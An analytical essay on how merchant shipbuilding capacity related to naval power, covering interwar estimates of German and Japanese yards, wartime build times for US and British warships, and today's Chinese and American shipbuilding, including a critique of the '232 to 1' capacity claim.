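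The United States planned more openly. The National Defense Act of 1920 made a senior War Department official responsible for preparing industry for war, and in 1922 the services set up an Army and Navy Munitions Board so that they would not compete for the same factories. The Army surveyed thousands of plants and gave each a provisional wartime task. The two services published a joint Industrial Mobilization Plan in the early 1930s and revised it several times, for the last time in 1939.

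The American planners met some of the same problems as the British. In December 1932, Brown told the Supply Board that the Americans had first consulted the heads of individual companies. Each had planned for his own product and ignored what else the district's factories would have to make. The Americans were now consulting people who knew a whole area. In 1938 Congress approved a small program of educational orders, the method Weir had urged in Britain.

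The mobilization plan assumed that the country would change from peace to war on a single date, which the planners called M-Day. Instead, American industry expanded in stages from 1939, with large foreign and domestic orders well before the United States was at war. President Roosevelt never put the plan into effect as written. The surveys of individual plants were still useful, but the timetable was not. The Navy took less part in the joint planning than the Army. It built ships in its own yards and in a few private ones it already knew well, so it had less need to search for suppliers.

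The Maritime Commission, which Congress created in 1936 to rebuild the merchant fleet, made a simpler estimate by counting yards and slips. Around 1937 it found only about ten yards, with fewer than fifty slips in total, that could build ocean-going ships at least 400 feet long. Naval orders already occupied many of those slips. The commission wanted 500 merchant ships in ten years, or 50 a year. If the Navy had used half the slips and each of the others had launched one merchant ship a year, the yards would have produced fewer than 25 a year.

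This was a sensible estimate of what existing yards could do in the next year or two, but not a limit on what the country could build by 1943, because it left out yards not yet built. Hog Island had gone from contract to first delivery in fifteen months, which was too late for the First World War but would have been soon enough for a longer war. The count also could not include empty waterfront, inland factories able to make ship parts, or workers with no shipyard experience, all of which the commission used in the Second World War.

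### Estimating German and Japanese yards

Foreign observers could count slips and measure docks, whose dimensions limited the size of the hulls built in them. They could usually learn when a ship was launched, and they could infer something about supplies of ore and metals from trade figures. But they could seldom see how many turrets or armor plates a factory finished, or how much material it had in stock. They also could not learn from inspecting a shipyard whether a government would give scarce steel to its navy or its army.

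In 1933 a British subcommittee on foreign industry reported that Italy was building thirty warships, as many as Britain. The Japanese navy owned twelve factories, no longer needed foreign suppliers and was about to start exporting. The subcommittee concluded that, among foreign countries, only those that had lost the war had less capacity to make munitions than in 1914. Germany was one of them, and in 1934 British service chiefs still thought it was some years from being a serious military threat.

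In June 1935 Britain agreed that Germany could have a fleet up to 35% the size of Britain's. Ministers accepted partly because they expected Hitler to build a fleet anyway, and the Admiralty hoped an agreement in Europe would free ships for East Asia. The German navy was then so small that it could build for several years before reaching the limit.

After the agreement, British officials thought more highly of German yards but expected shortages elsewhere to limit their output. Knowledge (XXG)'s *Anglo-German Naval Agreement* quotes an assessment, apparently from 1938, that credited Germany with a capacity for naval construction "little inferior to our own". But its author thought Germany unlikely to go much beyond the agreed figure in the next few years, because it was short of raw materials and foreign currency and gave priority to its army and air force. He still wanted to keep the agreement,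 in case Germany tried to match the British fleet.

This reasoning was better than the Admiralty's in 1909 because it separated what the yards could build from what the rest of the economy could support. Hitler denounced the agreement in April 1939, after approving the Z Plan for a much larger fleet. Germany began two of the plan's giant battleships that summer and abandoned them when war broke out. Its surface fleet was then still well below 35% of Britain's.

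The British were less accurate in estimating the size of individual ships. Germany told them that the *Bismarck* would be 35,000 tons, the treaty maximum, and the Admiralty broadly believed it. The ship was more than 41,000 tons. Hull dimensions and draft might have revealed the extra weight, but Germany supplied false figures for these too.

Wark, in *The Ultimate Enemy*, concludes that even accurate intelligence seldom overcomes people's tendency to believe what they want to. Germany's deception about the *Bismarck*'s weight fits this conclusion, since the Admiralty had pressed for naval agreements and had reason to hope that Germany was keeping them. Maiolo, in *The Royal Navy and Nazi Germany, 1933–39*, argues that the Admiralty's enthusiasm for these agreements was far more rational than earlier historians had thought. The assessment of Germany's shortages supports him, because the deception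 about one ship's weight did not invalidate the Admiralty's estimate of how many ships Germany could build.

Japan was harder to observe. Its obligations to share details of new ships ended when it left the treaties at the end of 1936, and it kept foreigners away from its naval yards. At Nagasaki, Mitsubishi hung screens of sisal rope around the slip where it was building the battleship *Musashi*. In early 1938 Britain, the United States and France asked Japan to confirm that it was not exceeding the treaty limits. Japan refused, so they assumed it was exceeding them and raised their own limit to 45,000 tons. British and American intelligence officers generally expected the new Japanese ships to be about that size, with 16-inch guns. The *Musashi* and its sister ship, the *Yamato*, were well over 60,000 tons and had 18.1-inch guns.

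The officers were right that Japan was building very large battleships, but they seem to have assumed that it would choose about the same maximum size as everyone else. They had some evidence about the number of hulls but hardly any about turrets and armor. The error also affected any estimate of Japanese industry, because making turrets for ships that large required a much stronger heavy industry than a count of battleships would suggest.

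### What Japanese planners expected from American yards

The Japanese naval staff had a much easier task, because the United States published its plans. In July 1940, after the fall of France, Congress passed the Two-Ocean Navy Act, which authorized about 1.3 million tons of new warships and increased the planned size of the fleet by roughly 70%. The naval staff could read the totals in the newspapers and compare them with its own building program, which Japanese industry was already struggling to carry out.

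Japanese naval officers had long believed that they needed about 70% of American strength to have a good chance in a war near Japan. In 1941 they calculated that they would have roughly that proportion at the end of the year, but that it would fall to about 65% in 1942, 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944.

| Forecast | Date | Main basis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany unlikely to go much beyond 35% of the British fleet | About 1938 | Shortages of materials and currency; priority for army and air force | Surface fleet well below 35% in 1939 |
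| *Bismarck* to be 35,000 tons | From 1936 | Figures supplied by Germany | More than 41,000 tons |
| New Japanese battleships to be about 45,000 tons, with 16-inch guns | 1938–1941 | Fragmentary reports and treaty-era sizes | Over 60,000 tons, with 18.1-inch guns |
| Japanese fleet to fall from 70% of American strength to 30% by 1944 | 1941 | Published American program | Direction right; the gap was wider by 1944, partly because of Japanese losses |

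The forecasts of fleet size were more accurate than those of ship size because they relied on evidence that was hard to hide, such as an act of Congress or a national shortage of materials. The British and Americans estimated ship size from what a rival had told them or from what they would have built themselves. For both estimates, planners also had to assume that governments would keep their existing priorities, which a war could change within months.

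Admiral Nagano Osami, the head of the naval staff, used the falling ratio to argue for an early decision. He told Japan's leaders in September 1941 that the country was growing weaker while its enemies grew stronger, but that it still had a chance of winning a war if it began one soon. Oil was the more urgent reason, since the United States had cut off supplies that summer and Japan's reserves would last about two years at most. But the forecast gave the navy another reason not to wait, because even with plenty of oil, Japan would have faced a far larger American fleet by 1943.

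The forecast was sound, but the conclusion depended on a short war. If the fighting lasted until 1944, Japan would face the larger fleet no matter when the war began. Its leaders hoped that early victories would persuade the United States to negotiate before the new ships were ready. The act had made the plan for those ships public years before most of them could fight, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor seventeen months after it passed.

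## What merchant and naval yards built from 1936 to 1945

When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the US Navy had 343 warships in commission and American yards were building another 344, not counting minesweepers, patrol craft and auxiliaries (Barrett 2005, *An Analysis of the Causal Factors Behind the United States Navy's Warship-Building*). Most of the large ships that later fought Japan had been ordered in peacetime from yards that already knew how to build them. Merchant yards also built many warships, but only smaller, simpler ones, designed without most of the parts that those yards could not make or install.

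### Battleships, fleet carriers and cruisers

Britain laid the keels of two battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the building halt ended, and of three more by July. These five ships, the *King George V* class, took 47 to 63 months to enter service, partly because of the shortage of turrets. The largest German and Japanese battleships took about 50 months. The ten new American battleships took 29 to 41 months, and the Navy had started all of them by January 1941. Navy yards at Brooklyn, Philadelphia and Norfolk built seven of the ten. The other three came from Camden, Newport News and Quincy, the private yards that had kept their experience of large warships through the 1920s.

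Blohm und Voss in Hamburg came closest to building a battleship with merchant shipbuilding capacity alone. It laid the keel of the *Bismarck* in July 1936, but it had built battlecruisers before the First World War, and Krupp supplied the heavy guns.

Barrett allows three years or more for an aircraft carrier, and Postan's official history, *British War Production* (1952), gives three years as the minimum for a British fleet carrier. American yards were much faster during the war. The *Essex*, the first of a class of 24, took 20 months, and the next nine ships took between 14 and 21. According to Jan Drent's review of Thomas Heinrich's *Warship Builders* (2020), Newport News built nine of the class. The yard had specialized in carriers since 1930, when it won the contract for the *Ranger* after the other two large private builders agreed to bid higher.

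Established American yards took about two years to build a *Cleveland*-class light cruiser. The Cramp yard in Philadelphia, which had closed in 1927, reopened in 1940 with government money and began its first cruiser in August 1941. It delivered the ship 29 months later, more than three years after reopening. When it reopened, Cramp still had its waterfront and some of its buildings, but its workforce had been gone for 13 years.

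Destroyers are the best ships for comparing old yards with new ones, because so many yards built them to the same few designs. McCarton and Garzke trace 415 destroyers that American yards began from September 1940 onward, which took an average of 11.5 months from keel laying to commissioning. The experienced yards of Federal, at Kearny in New Jersey, and Bath, in Maine, averaged 7.7 and 8.2 months. Todd's new yard in Seattle averaged 15.5 months, and Gulf Shipbuilding in Alabama, which had never built a destroyer, needed 23.7 months. Time's *U.S. At War*, a wartime report, put the building time at a little more than eight months, which only the best yards achieved.

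The Puget Sound Navy Yard had built destroyers before and still averaged 22.7 months, so experience did not guarantee speed. An early start also mattered. Ten of the fourteen yards had laid their first destroyer keels by May 1941, and they built 396 of the 415 ships.

### Heinrich's case against the Liberty ship as a model

During the war, American yards built more than 2,700 Liberty ships, which were plain, slow cargo carriers, and cut the time to build one from about eight months to about six weeks. The best-known builder was Henry Kaiser, a construction contractor previously known for building dams. His success suggests that a country with enough steel and willing workers can mass-produce ships of any kind.

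Heinrich argues in *Anglo-American Naval Shipbuilding and Industrial Mobilization, 1937-1945* that this model is "inapplicable to naval shipbuilding". Yards in both countries built battleships, carriers and destroyers in small batches and relied on skilled workers and many subcontractors. The Americans pulled ahead because they adopted welding and prefabrication earlier, their government spent heavily on the yards, and the US Navy let each yard specialize, while the Admiralty usually gave a British yard many types of ship.

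Destroyers would have been hard to build on an assembly line because the Navy kept changing them as it learned from the fighting. It replaced the antiaircraft guns on the *Fletcher* class, then added more, and some ships left the yard with the old guns because the new ones were scarce. In September 1943 it moved the combat information center, where officers plotted radar contacts, on the next class of destroyer. That change alone delayed the program by five months. Cargo ships needed far fewer such changes.

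Components were another obstacle. Vice Admiral Samuel Robinson, who ran the Navy's procurement office, wrote in September 1942 that expanding the factories for ships' components had been much harder than building slips, and that the factories had caused more of the delay. Shortages of turbines, gears and boiler fans delayed some destroyers. The Navy eventually spent $1.5 billion on shipyards and other naval establishments, and another $400 million on plants that made parts such as motors, turbines and gears.

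Heinrich also challenges the idea that converted civilian factories built the fleet, pointing in *Industrial Mobilization of State-Owned Enterprise* to the government's own navy yards, which the Roosevelt administration enlarged during the New Deal. The Naval Historical Center's *Building the Navy's Bases in World War II* dates the main expansion from 1938. During the war, these yards employed about a third of the workers who built warships. In *Fighting Ships that Require Knowledge and Experience* (2014), Heinrich concludes that existing capabilities were vital to the country's war economy.

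Even the experienced yards had to change how they worked. *Preparing For War, 1937-1941, Part 1*, a history of the Brooklyn Navy Yard, describes an absolute shortage of shipyard labor before the United States entered the war. The navy yards, which had kept a core of people who could plan and teach the work, hired and trained huge numbers of newcomers and divided skilled jobs into simpler ones.

The case is strong for destroyers and larger ships, but weaker for simple warships. Consolidated Steel used Navy money to turn a small fabrication yard at Orange, Texas, into a warship yard. The yard averaged 12.7 months per destroyer, about 65% longer than Federal's yard at Kearny. For destroyer escorts, which were smaller and slower ships, it averaged 6.6 months, only 6% longer than Federal's own new yard at Newark. Timing may explain some of the difference, because Orange built its first destroyers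 before its escorts. But inexperience evidently slowed a yard much less when the ship was simpler.

### Taking the hard parts out of an escort

One way to simplify a warship was to make it slower. The power a ship needs rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so halving the speed cuts the power to about an eighth. A *Fletcher*-class destroyer needed 60,000 horsepower to reach about 36 knots. A British Flower-class corvette, less than half its size, needed only 2,750 horsepower to reach 16 knots. At that power the Admiralty could use a reciprocating (piston) steam engine, which ordinary marine engine works already made, instead of turbines and reduction gears.

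Smith's Dock, a yard on the river Tees, based the corvette on a whale catcher it had built. The hull followed merchant practice, and the main weapons were depth charges and one 4-inch gun. The Admiralty ordered the first corvettes in July 1939, and the *Gladiolus* entered service in April 1940. British and Canadian yards, most of them merchant builders, built more than 250, usually in less than a year each.

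The Admiralty had intended the corvettes for coastal waters, but after the fall of France it needed them in the Atlantic. They rolled badly, soaked and exhausted their crews, and were slightly slower than a surfaced German submarine. They were also late, and according to Postan, sixteen from earlier programs were still unfinished in the spring of 1941. In October 1942 Britain had 445 ocean-going escorts and wanted 1,050. The Admiralty preferred the frigate, a larger ship with two propellers, but it kept ordering corvettes because they would arrive sooner.

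The American destroyer escort was faster and better armed. Its designers used thin steel plate, a flush deck and prefabricated sections that workers welded together. In *Technology as a Factor in the Gulf Coast Shipbuilding Industry, 1900-1945*, Robert Peebles (1980) argues that welding and mass-production methods mattered as much as federal money in bringing southern yards into the war effort.

American merchant yards mostly stayed out of the escort program at first because they were full of cargo ship orders. The Navy used its own yards and paid for new ones. Bethlehem's emergency yard at Hingham, Massachusetts, cost the government $35 million and built 75 escorts, taking an average of 5.2 months for each. The Brown yard in Houston, whose owners had built roads and dams, completed 61, averaging 6.3 months each. Seventeen yards finished 505 escorts in all.

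The program started slowly despite these short building times. President Roosevelt authorized it in August 1941, but only two escorts were in commission at the end of January 1943. The first problem was a shortage of diesel engines. The original design needed eight, but 254 ships received only four each. The first class could make about 19 knots instead of the planned 24. Landing craft then took priority for most of 1942 because the Allies hoped to invade France that September. The Navy had fewer than 40 escorts in June 1943, too few to affect that spring's decisive convoy battles. It had more than 300 by January 1944, and it canceled over 400 others.

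### Frigates on the Great Lakes

In June 1942 the Maritime Commission, which ran American merchant shipbuilding, proposed that its yards build escorts too. It reasoned that more escorts would sink more submarines, so fewer merchant ships would need replacing. The government rejected the idea because steel was short and no yards were idle. By December some yards on the Great Lakes were running out of work, local politicians wanted new orders for them, and Roosevelt told the commission to go ahead.

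The result was the *Tacoma* class, 96 frigates based on a British design. Seven of the ten yards were on the Great Lakes. All ten launched hulls quickly, on average 2.6 months after laying the keel, but fitting out took about eight months more. Ford had the same difficulty fitting out its Eagle boats in 1918.

Three coastal yards averaged 7.4 months for the whole job, and the Great Lakes yards averaged 14.4. Some of the lake builders damaged bearings by aligning the engines while they were cold. Geography caused more trouble. The frigates were too long for the locks on the way to the St. Lawrence River, so crews had to tow them down the Mississippi. They left off the masts to pass under Chicago's bridges, and strapped on pontoons because a frigate drew 13 feet and the river channel was only 9 feet deep. Ice also closed the route out of Lake Superior from mid-November to mid-April. The *Hingham*,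 launched in August 1943, did not enter service until November 1944.

The commission had planned to deliver 69 frigates by the end of 1943 and reached that number in June 1944. The Allies had largely won the Battle of the Atlantic by then, and the Navy turned 24 of the frigates into weather ships.

### Carriers on merchant lines

Merchant hulls could also serve as carriers, which needed no heavy turrets. In 1941 the US Navy converted the cargo liner *Mormacmail* into the escort carrier *Long Island* in about three months. Britain wanted many such ships, but Postan explains that they depended on a supply of fast merchant ships, and that most had to come from the United States.

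In 1942 Kaiser offered to build escort carriers in quantity. The Navy's shipbuilding officials turned him down, but Roosevelt overruled them in June. Kaiser's yard at Vancouver, Washington, had opened that year to build merchant ships. Its carriers, the *Casablanca* class, had a hull derived from a merchant design and used piston engines because turbines were scarce. They carried about 28 aircraft and could make 19 knots.

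Kaiser's first carrier took eight months and arrived in July 1943, well behind schedule, but Kaiser delivered all 50 carriers in the order by July 1944. No other wartime program came so close to mass-producing a major warship. The carriers were useful for escorting convoys, ferrying aircraft and supporting landings, but they were slow and had little protection. When a Japanese submarine torpedoed the *Liscome Bay* in November 1943, the bombs stored aboard exploded and more than 600 men died.

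Very few ships designed during the war entered service before it ended, according to Norbert Doerry, a US Navy ship expert cited in Defense Media Network's *NAVSEA ship experts say history inform future naval shipbuilding expansion*. The *Casablanca* class was one of the exceptions, and its simplicity made that possible.

The British light fleet carrier was a more ambitious compromise, with a hull built largely to merchant standards but cruiser machinery and the ability to operate with the main fleet. Postan gives two years as the minimum building time, a year less than for a large carrier. The Admiralty ordered sixteen in 1942, and yards had begun ten by January 1943. All ten went to established warship builders, even though the design was meant to suit merchant yards. The *Colossus*, the first to finish, took 30 months. Shortages of labor and heavy castings delayed others, and none of the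 class fought in the war.

The US Navy got light carriers sooner by having nine unfinished *Cleveland*-class cruisers at Camden completed as carriers. The first, the *Independence*, entered service in January 1943, a year after the Navy ordered the change, and all nine were ready by the end of 1943. They were fast enough to keep up with the fleet, unlike Kaiser's ships. A half-built warship was a better starting point for a fleet carrier than a merchant hull, but only a country with many warships already under construction could use this method.

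### Landing ships from bridge builders

The landing ship, tank (LST) was a 328-foot vessel designed to run onto a beach and unload tanks through doors in its bow. It had a flat bottom, simple lines, diesel engines of a type also used in locomotives, and a speed of only about 11 knots. Workers who knew how to weld bridges or storage tanks could build most of it.

American yards built more than 1,000 LSTs, about two-thirds of them at five inland yards on the Ohio and Illinois rivers. Several of the inland yards belonged to structural steel firms, such as American Bridge and Chicago Bridge & Iron. The first inland LST entered service in December 1942, about ten months after Congress authorized the program. Building times fell to around four months in 1943 and two by 1945. An empty LST drew less than 8 feet, so it could go down the Mississippi without the pontoons the frigates needed.

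The main problem was that shipbuilding programs competed for parts and space. LSTs and destroyer escorts used the same vital machinery, and in 1942 there was not enough for both. The navy yards at Boston and Philadelphia stopped laying down escorts for several months to build LSTs. Norfolk launched part of the bottom of the battleship *Kentucky* early to free its slip for LSTs.

Britain tried something similar with smaller landing craft. From 1940 the Admiralty had structural engineering firms weld hull sections, at first no heavier than five tons, for shipyards to assemble. By early 1943 some firms could produce a tank landing craft in about two and a half months, down from six. The firms were then making hulls faster than the engine works could supply diesel engines. In the months before the Normandy landings, the program outgrew the engineering firms, and part of it moved back into the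 shipyards. To make room for full-size landing ships, the Admiralty removed the keels of a destroyer, two submarines and the carrier *Eagle*.

### Merchant ships as a reserve

By the end of 1941 Britain had converted about 2,000 vessels for war service. In the last four months of 1939, yards turned 498 trawlers, drifters and similar craft into minesweepers and submarine hunters. Converting a small patrol vessel often took less than a month, but an antiaircraft ship took eight to eleven months and a depot ship for destroyers took about seventeen.

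The armed merchant cruisers were the liners that American delegates had worried about in 1927. Britain had requisitioned fifty by October 1939 and armed them with old 6-inch guns, mostly from stores. The ships patrolled distant waters and escorted convoys because the navy had too few regular cruisers for this work.

The navy lost fifteen of these liners. German submarines sank ten, German surface ships sank three, Japanese aircraft sank one, and an accidental fire destroyed one. The battlecruiser *Scharnhorst* sank the *Rawalpindi* in November 1939, less than three months after the navy took the liner over. A year later the *Jervis Bay* fought the heavily armed *Admiral Scheer* alone to protect a convoy of 37 merchant ships. The *Jervis Bay* sank, but most of the convoy escaped. From 1941 the navy gradually turned many of the surviving liners into troopships, which made better use of their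 size.

A converted ship could occasionally defeat a real cruiser by surprise. In November 1941 the *Kormoran*, a German cargo ship with hidden 5.9-inch guns, let the Australian cruiser *Sydney* come very close and sank it, but was also lost.

Japan had subsidized or designed several ships with conversion in mind, and it turned seven passenger liners and five naval auxiliaries into aircraft carriers between 1940 and 1944.

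### What the warships cost in merchant tonnage

Conversions took workers who could have built new ships. In the spring of 1940, conversion work was delaying seventy new British naval vessels by one to five months. Refits, repairs and conversions used more than a third of the naval shipbuilding workforce that year. Partly for this reason, British yards finished only 126 naval ships in about the first year of war, although the Admiralty had expected 213.

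Britain cut back on large warships first. In March 1940 the Admiralty gave up that year's share of its long-term program to find capacity for small escorts and release steel for merchant ships. It later postponed new battleships too. British yards laid down no fleet carriers between the spring of 1939 and the spring of 1942. Army tanks also used some of the armor plate, which left the navy with 16,500 tons and helped limit the number of large ships it could begin in 1941.

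In October 1942 the British War Cabinet gave escorts priority over additional cargo ships. Prefabrication could supply many of the corvette hulls, but their engines came from the same works that supplied merchant ships. The decision therefore reduced merchant building by at least 100,000 gross tons, or about fourteen 7,000-ton cargo ships. Landing craft and landing ships took roughly another 80,000 tons from the merchant plan for 1944. British merchant output fell from 1.3 million tons in 1942 to just over 1 million in 1944.

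The United States mass-produced cargo ships, which freed British slips and engines for escorts. In that sense the Liberty ship contributed a good deal to naval power, even though it was a poor model for building warships.

The United States also had to choose between uses of steel and labor, despite its much larger industry. In April 1942 steel was so short that the government canceled 48 minesweepers and 58 submarine chasers. The number of workers building and repairing naval vessels rose from 443,500 in January 1942 to about 1.05 million in July 1943. By then, officials were allocating labor between industries in most manufacturing areas.

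Japan had no ally that could replace its merchant fleet. It began the war with about 6 million tons of merchant shipping. In 1942 it built only about 260,000 tons and lost about a million. Much of the shipbuilding industry gave priority to warships and naval repairs. The government then simplified its cargo ship designs and shifted yards and steel toward building them, and output reached about 1.7 million tons in 1944. But Japan lost nearly 4 million tons that year, largely because it had built too few escorts to protect its merchant ships.

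### One year, two years and four

The times in the table run from the order, the decision to build or the requisition until the first ship entered service, so they include the months before yards laid a keel.

| Ship type | Source | Months to first delivery | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| British minesweeping and antisubmarine trawlers and similar craft | Converted civilian vessels | About 1 | 957 by the end of 1941 |
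| British armed merchant cruisers | Converted liners | 1–2 | About 50 |
| Flower-class corvettes | Mostly existing merchant yards | 9 | More than 250 |
| Inland LSTs | Mostly new yards of steel firms | 10 | About two-thirds of more than 1,000 |
| *Tacoma*-class frigates | Merchant yards | About 10 | 96 |
| *Independence*-class light carriers | Converted from unfinished cruisers | 12 | 9 |
| *Casablanca*-class escort carriers | New merchant yard | 13 | 50 |
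| American destroyer escorts | Navy yards and new or expanded private yards | 14 | 505 |
| *Essex*-class fleet carriers | Established naval builders and navy yards | About 30 | 17 by the end of the war |
| British light fleet carriers | Established naval builders | About 33 | 10 begun by January 1943 |

A large merchant fleet could provide hundreds of patrol craft and minesweepers and several dozen armed liners within a year. Merchant yards could add the first corvettes in that time if the design was ready. These ships could protect trade against submarines and mines but could not fight an enemy battle fleet. A government would also need guns in storage, as Britain had, because new ones would arrive too late for many of the conversions.

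Shipyards could increase output much more in two years. Kaiser's yard delivered all 50 of its carriers within about 25 months of Roosevelt's decision, and the destroyer escort program went from its first orders to well over 200 ships in about the same time. By then, a country with a large steel industry could build escorts, landing ships and slow carriers faster than most navies could lose them. But someone had to pay for engine factories early, and the country had to accept fewer cargo ships unless an ally could supply them.

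In four years, a government could build new yards, train their workers and expand the factories that supplied them. The new yards at Orange and Seattle produced 84 destroyers, though more slowly than the best established builders. Britain needed about four years to build one battleship, even if an experienced yard started at once and the turrets arrived on time. Merchant shipbuilding could supply such a program with steelworkers, welders and engines for smaller ships, but the few naval builders and navy yards still produced nearly all the battleships, fleet carriers and cruisers.

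## Commercial shipbuilding and naval power since 1945

Recent history can show whether merchant shipbuilding leads to naval strength, but not how governments behave under a treaty limit, because no treaty limits the main navies today. By the 1980s, American naval strength no longer depended on merchant shipbuilding. The government stopped subsidizing the construction of merchant ships in 1981, and orders for large ones almost ceased, yet the Navy grew to nearly 600 ships by 1987. A few specialized yards that relied mainly on naval orders built its warships. China later built up its merchant industry and navy together, often in the same yards.

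### Who builds merchant ships now

*Current Status of Japan Shipbuilding Industry*, from the Japanese ship exporters' association (JSEA), gives the tonnage each country completed in 2025. MarineLink's *Global Shipyard Orderbook Up 13%, China Dominates* (2026) reports an estimate by BIMCO, a shipowners' association, of ships on order. BIMCO measures these orders in compensated gross tons, which give more weight to ships that take more work to build.

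| | Share of gross tonnage completed in 2025 | Share of ships on order, 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 52.6% | 64% |
| South Korea | 27.6% | 19% |
| Japan | 14.0% | 6% |
| Everyone else, including the United States | 5.8% | 11% |

The American share was 0.11% in 2024 and effectively zero in 2025, according to *Charting a New Course* (Funaiole 2026), testimony to Congress by a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

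China's lead is still growing. Its yards won 74% of the work ordered in the year to September 2026. To deliver on time, they must raise annual output from 22.7 million compensated gross tons in 2025 to 44 million in 2028. According to official figures in Global Times' *Shipbuilding industry is defined by both competition and cooperation* (2026), an editorial in a state newspaper, output in the first nine months of 2026 was already up by half from a year earlier.

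BIMCO's chief analyst warned that some of this new capacity could stand idle if orders weaken. When that happened in Britain around 1930, shipbuilders bought surplus yards and closed them permanently. China closed or merged many small yards after the 2008 financial crisis, but the state also gave the larger ones naval contracts to sustain them through the downturn, according to *Ship Wars* (2025), a CSIS study of 307 Chinese shipyards by Funaiole, Hart and Powers-Riggs.

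### The claim of 232 to 1

The widely repeated claim that China has over 200 times American shipbuilding capacity comes from a single US Office of Naval Intelligence slide that circulated online in July 2023. According to The War Zone's *Alarming Navy Intel Slide Warns Of China's 200 Times Greater Shipbuilding Capacity*, the slide put Chinese capacity at about 23.25 million gross tons and American capacity at less than 100,000, a ratio of at least 232 to 1. The Navy confirmed that the slide was authentic, but a spokesperson told Fox News that the office had compiled it from public sources for a general briefing, not as a deep study of Chinese commercial shipbuilding.

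Others soon applied the ratio to warships. Modern Diplomacy's *China has the capacity to build combat ships* (2023) claimed in its headline that China could build warships at 200 times the American rate.

The figures almost certainly describe merchant ships, because they are in gross tons, a measure of volume used for merchant ships, while navies measure ships by weight. *Ship Wars* reports that Chinese yards completed about 164 million gross tons of merchant ships from 2019 to 2024, an average of 27 million a year. The slide's 23 million is therefore close to an ordinary year's merchant output, not an estimate of what the yards could build if they stopped taking merchant orders and worked for the navy.

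The ratio is also unstable because the American figure is so small. On 2024 shares it would have been more than 450 to 1, and on 2025 shares it can't be calculated because the United States built almost no merchant ships. But American yards kept building destroyers and submarines throughout.

Even in the yards that build China's warships, naval work accounts for so little of the output that total tonnage is a poor measure of it. Four of these yards launched at least 39 warships between 2019 and 2023, with a combined weight of over 550,000 tons, more than that of the whole Royal Navy. In the same years they built 19 million gross tons of merchant ships. The units differ, but if the tons were simply added together, warships would make up less than 3% of the total.

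The ratio of warships in service is very different. In 2022 China had 351 and the United States had 294, or about 1.2 to 1, and the US Navy expects China to have 425 by 2030. This measure is also flawed, because it ignores the larger average size of American ships, but it counts warships directly.

### How Chinese yards combine the two trades

Funaiole and colleagues sorted the 307 yards by their ties to the Chinese military. Most of the yards with close ties belong to the China State Shipbuilding Corporation (CSSC), a state-owned group that is both the world's largest merchant shipbuilder and the Chinese navy's main supplier.

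| Type of yard | Yards | Share of Chinese merchant tonnage, 2019–2024 | Share of that tonnage for foreign buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSSC yards known to build warships | 12 | 17% | 75% |
| Other CSSC yards | 23 | 23% | 76% |
| Yards of other state-owned firms | 46 | 24% | 58% |
| Private and foreign-owned yards | 226 | 36% | 71% |

Twelve yards build nearly all of China's modern navy, and the other 295 produce 83% of its merchant tonnage. Britain's warship building was similarly concentrated between the world wars.

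At the 12 yards, naval and commercial work most visibly share space. Jiangnan and Hudong-Zhonghua stand side by side on Changxing Island near Shanghai, where CSSC is finishing a $2.6 billion expansion that will be 7.7 kilometers long. Satellite photographs show warships and container ships under construction next to each other there. Jiangnan built merchant ships for Evergreen, a Taiwanese shipping line, beside the aircraft carrier *Fujian*, which is named after the province from which China would probably launch an invasion of Taiwan. The Guangzhou yard on Longxue Island and the Dalian yard, which completed China's first two carriers, also do both kinds of work.

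The evidence about workers is less specific. Jiangnan's chief engineer has urged the industry to apply merchant building methods to warships. Funaiole and colleagues list personnel among the resources that CSSC can move between merchant and naval shipbuilding. They also think its merchant yards may lend staff to its naval yards or make parts for them.

Steady work helps keep such a workforce together. According to CSIS's *Murky Waters*, merchant orders keep the shared production lines busy in peacetime, and naval orders can do the same in a slump. By one estimate, an aircraft carrier gives a yard as much work as ten supertankers. The difference in cost is even larger. Unofficial estimates put the carrier *Fujian* at $6–8 billion, while a supertanker costs $130–140 million.

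Merchant orders also bring in foreign money. In 2024 Hudong-Zhonghua signed a contract worth nearly $6 billion to build 18 gas carriers for Qatar. China exported $165 billion of merchant ships from 2019 to 2024. Because CSSC built about 40% of the country's tonnage, Funaiole and colleagues estimate that CSSC earned at least $66 billion from exports.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a yard's docks and cranes cost $400 million a year to maintain and warships occupy a quarter of its space. If merchant ships fill the rest and pay their share, the navy has to cover $100 million. If the merchant orders disappear and the yard stays open, the navy has to cover all $400 million. *Ship Wars* calls merchant revenue an effective subsidy for the navy. Funaiole was more careful before Congress in 2026, testifying that the money probably helps to cover shared costs but that nobody can trace it through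 CSSC's accounts, and his later wording fits the evidence better.

Engines were a harder problem. Chinese firms had long struggled to design marine diesels as good as European ones, so they built at least 528 engines of German and French design under license for the navy between 2001 and 2022. European governments allowed this because the engines also had civilian uses. The gas turbines that drive large, fast warships took longer. The United States restricted sales after the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989, and a Ukrainian firm agreed to license its design in 1993. China had its own version by 2004, but it still needed imported cooling blades. China's merchant industry made diesels easier to get, but more merchant shipbuilding capacity would not have supplied the turbines.

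It is also unclear how easily a purely merchant yard could convert to naval work. In 2016 a CSSC entity transferred the assets of Qingdao Beihai, one of its most productive merchant yards, to a submarine builder. A spokesperson promised that the combined yard would build frigates and amphibious ships as well as merchant vessels. As of 2025, Funaiole and colleagues had still found no direct evidence of naval construction at Qingdao Beihai. They expect conversion to be more expensive at yards outside CSSC, which lack secure facilities and staff with security clearance. In a war, however, the government could order those yards to build or repair warships.

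### What a merchant yard still cannot make

A modern destroyer needs radar, sonar, missiles and a combat system (the computers that combine sensor data and direct the weapons). Merchant yards make none of these, just as earlier merchant yards made no armor or turrets. Funaiole acknowledged in his testimony that warships and merchant ships differ substantially in design and construction, and that building both in the same yard may make individual yards less efficient.

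Building nuclear-powered ships is even more specialized. Only two American yards, Electric Boat and Newport News, build nuclear submarines, and only Newport News builds nuclear-powered carriers. The Bohai yard builds China's nuclear submarines.

Navies also use up missiles in a war, and factories outside the shipbuilding industry have to replace them. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee concluded that American operations in 2026 had exposed "the insufficient depth of U.S. munitions stocks". A navy that doubled its fleet without making more missiles would not have enough to fill every ship's launchers.

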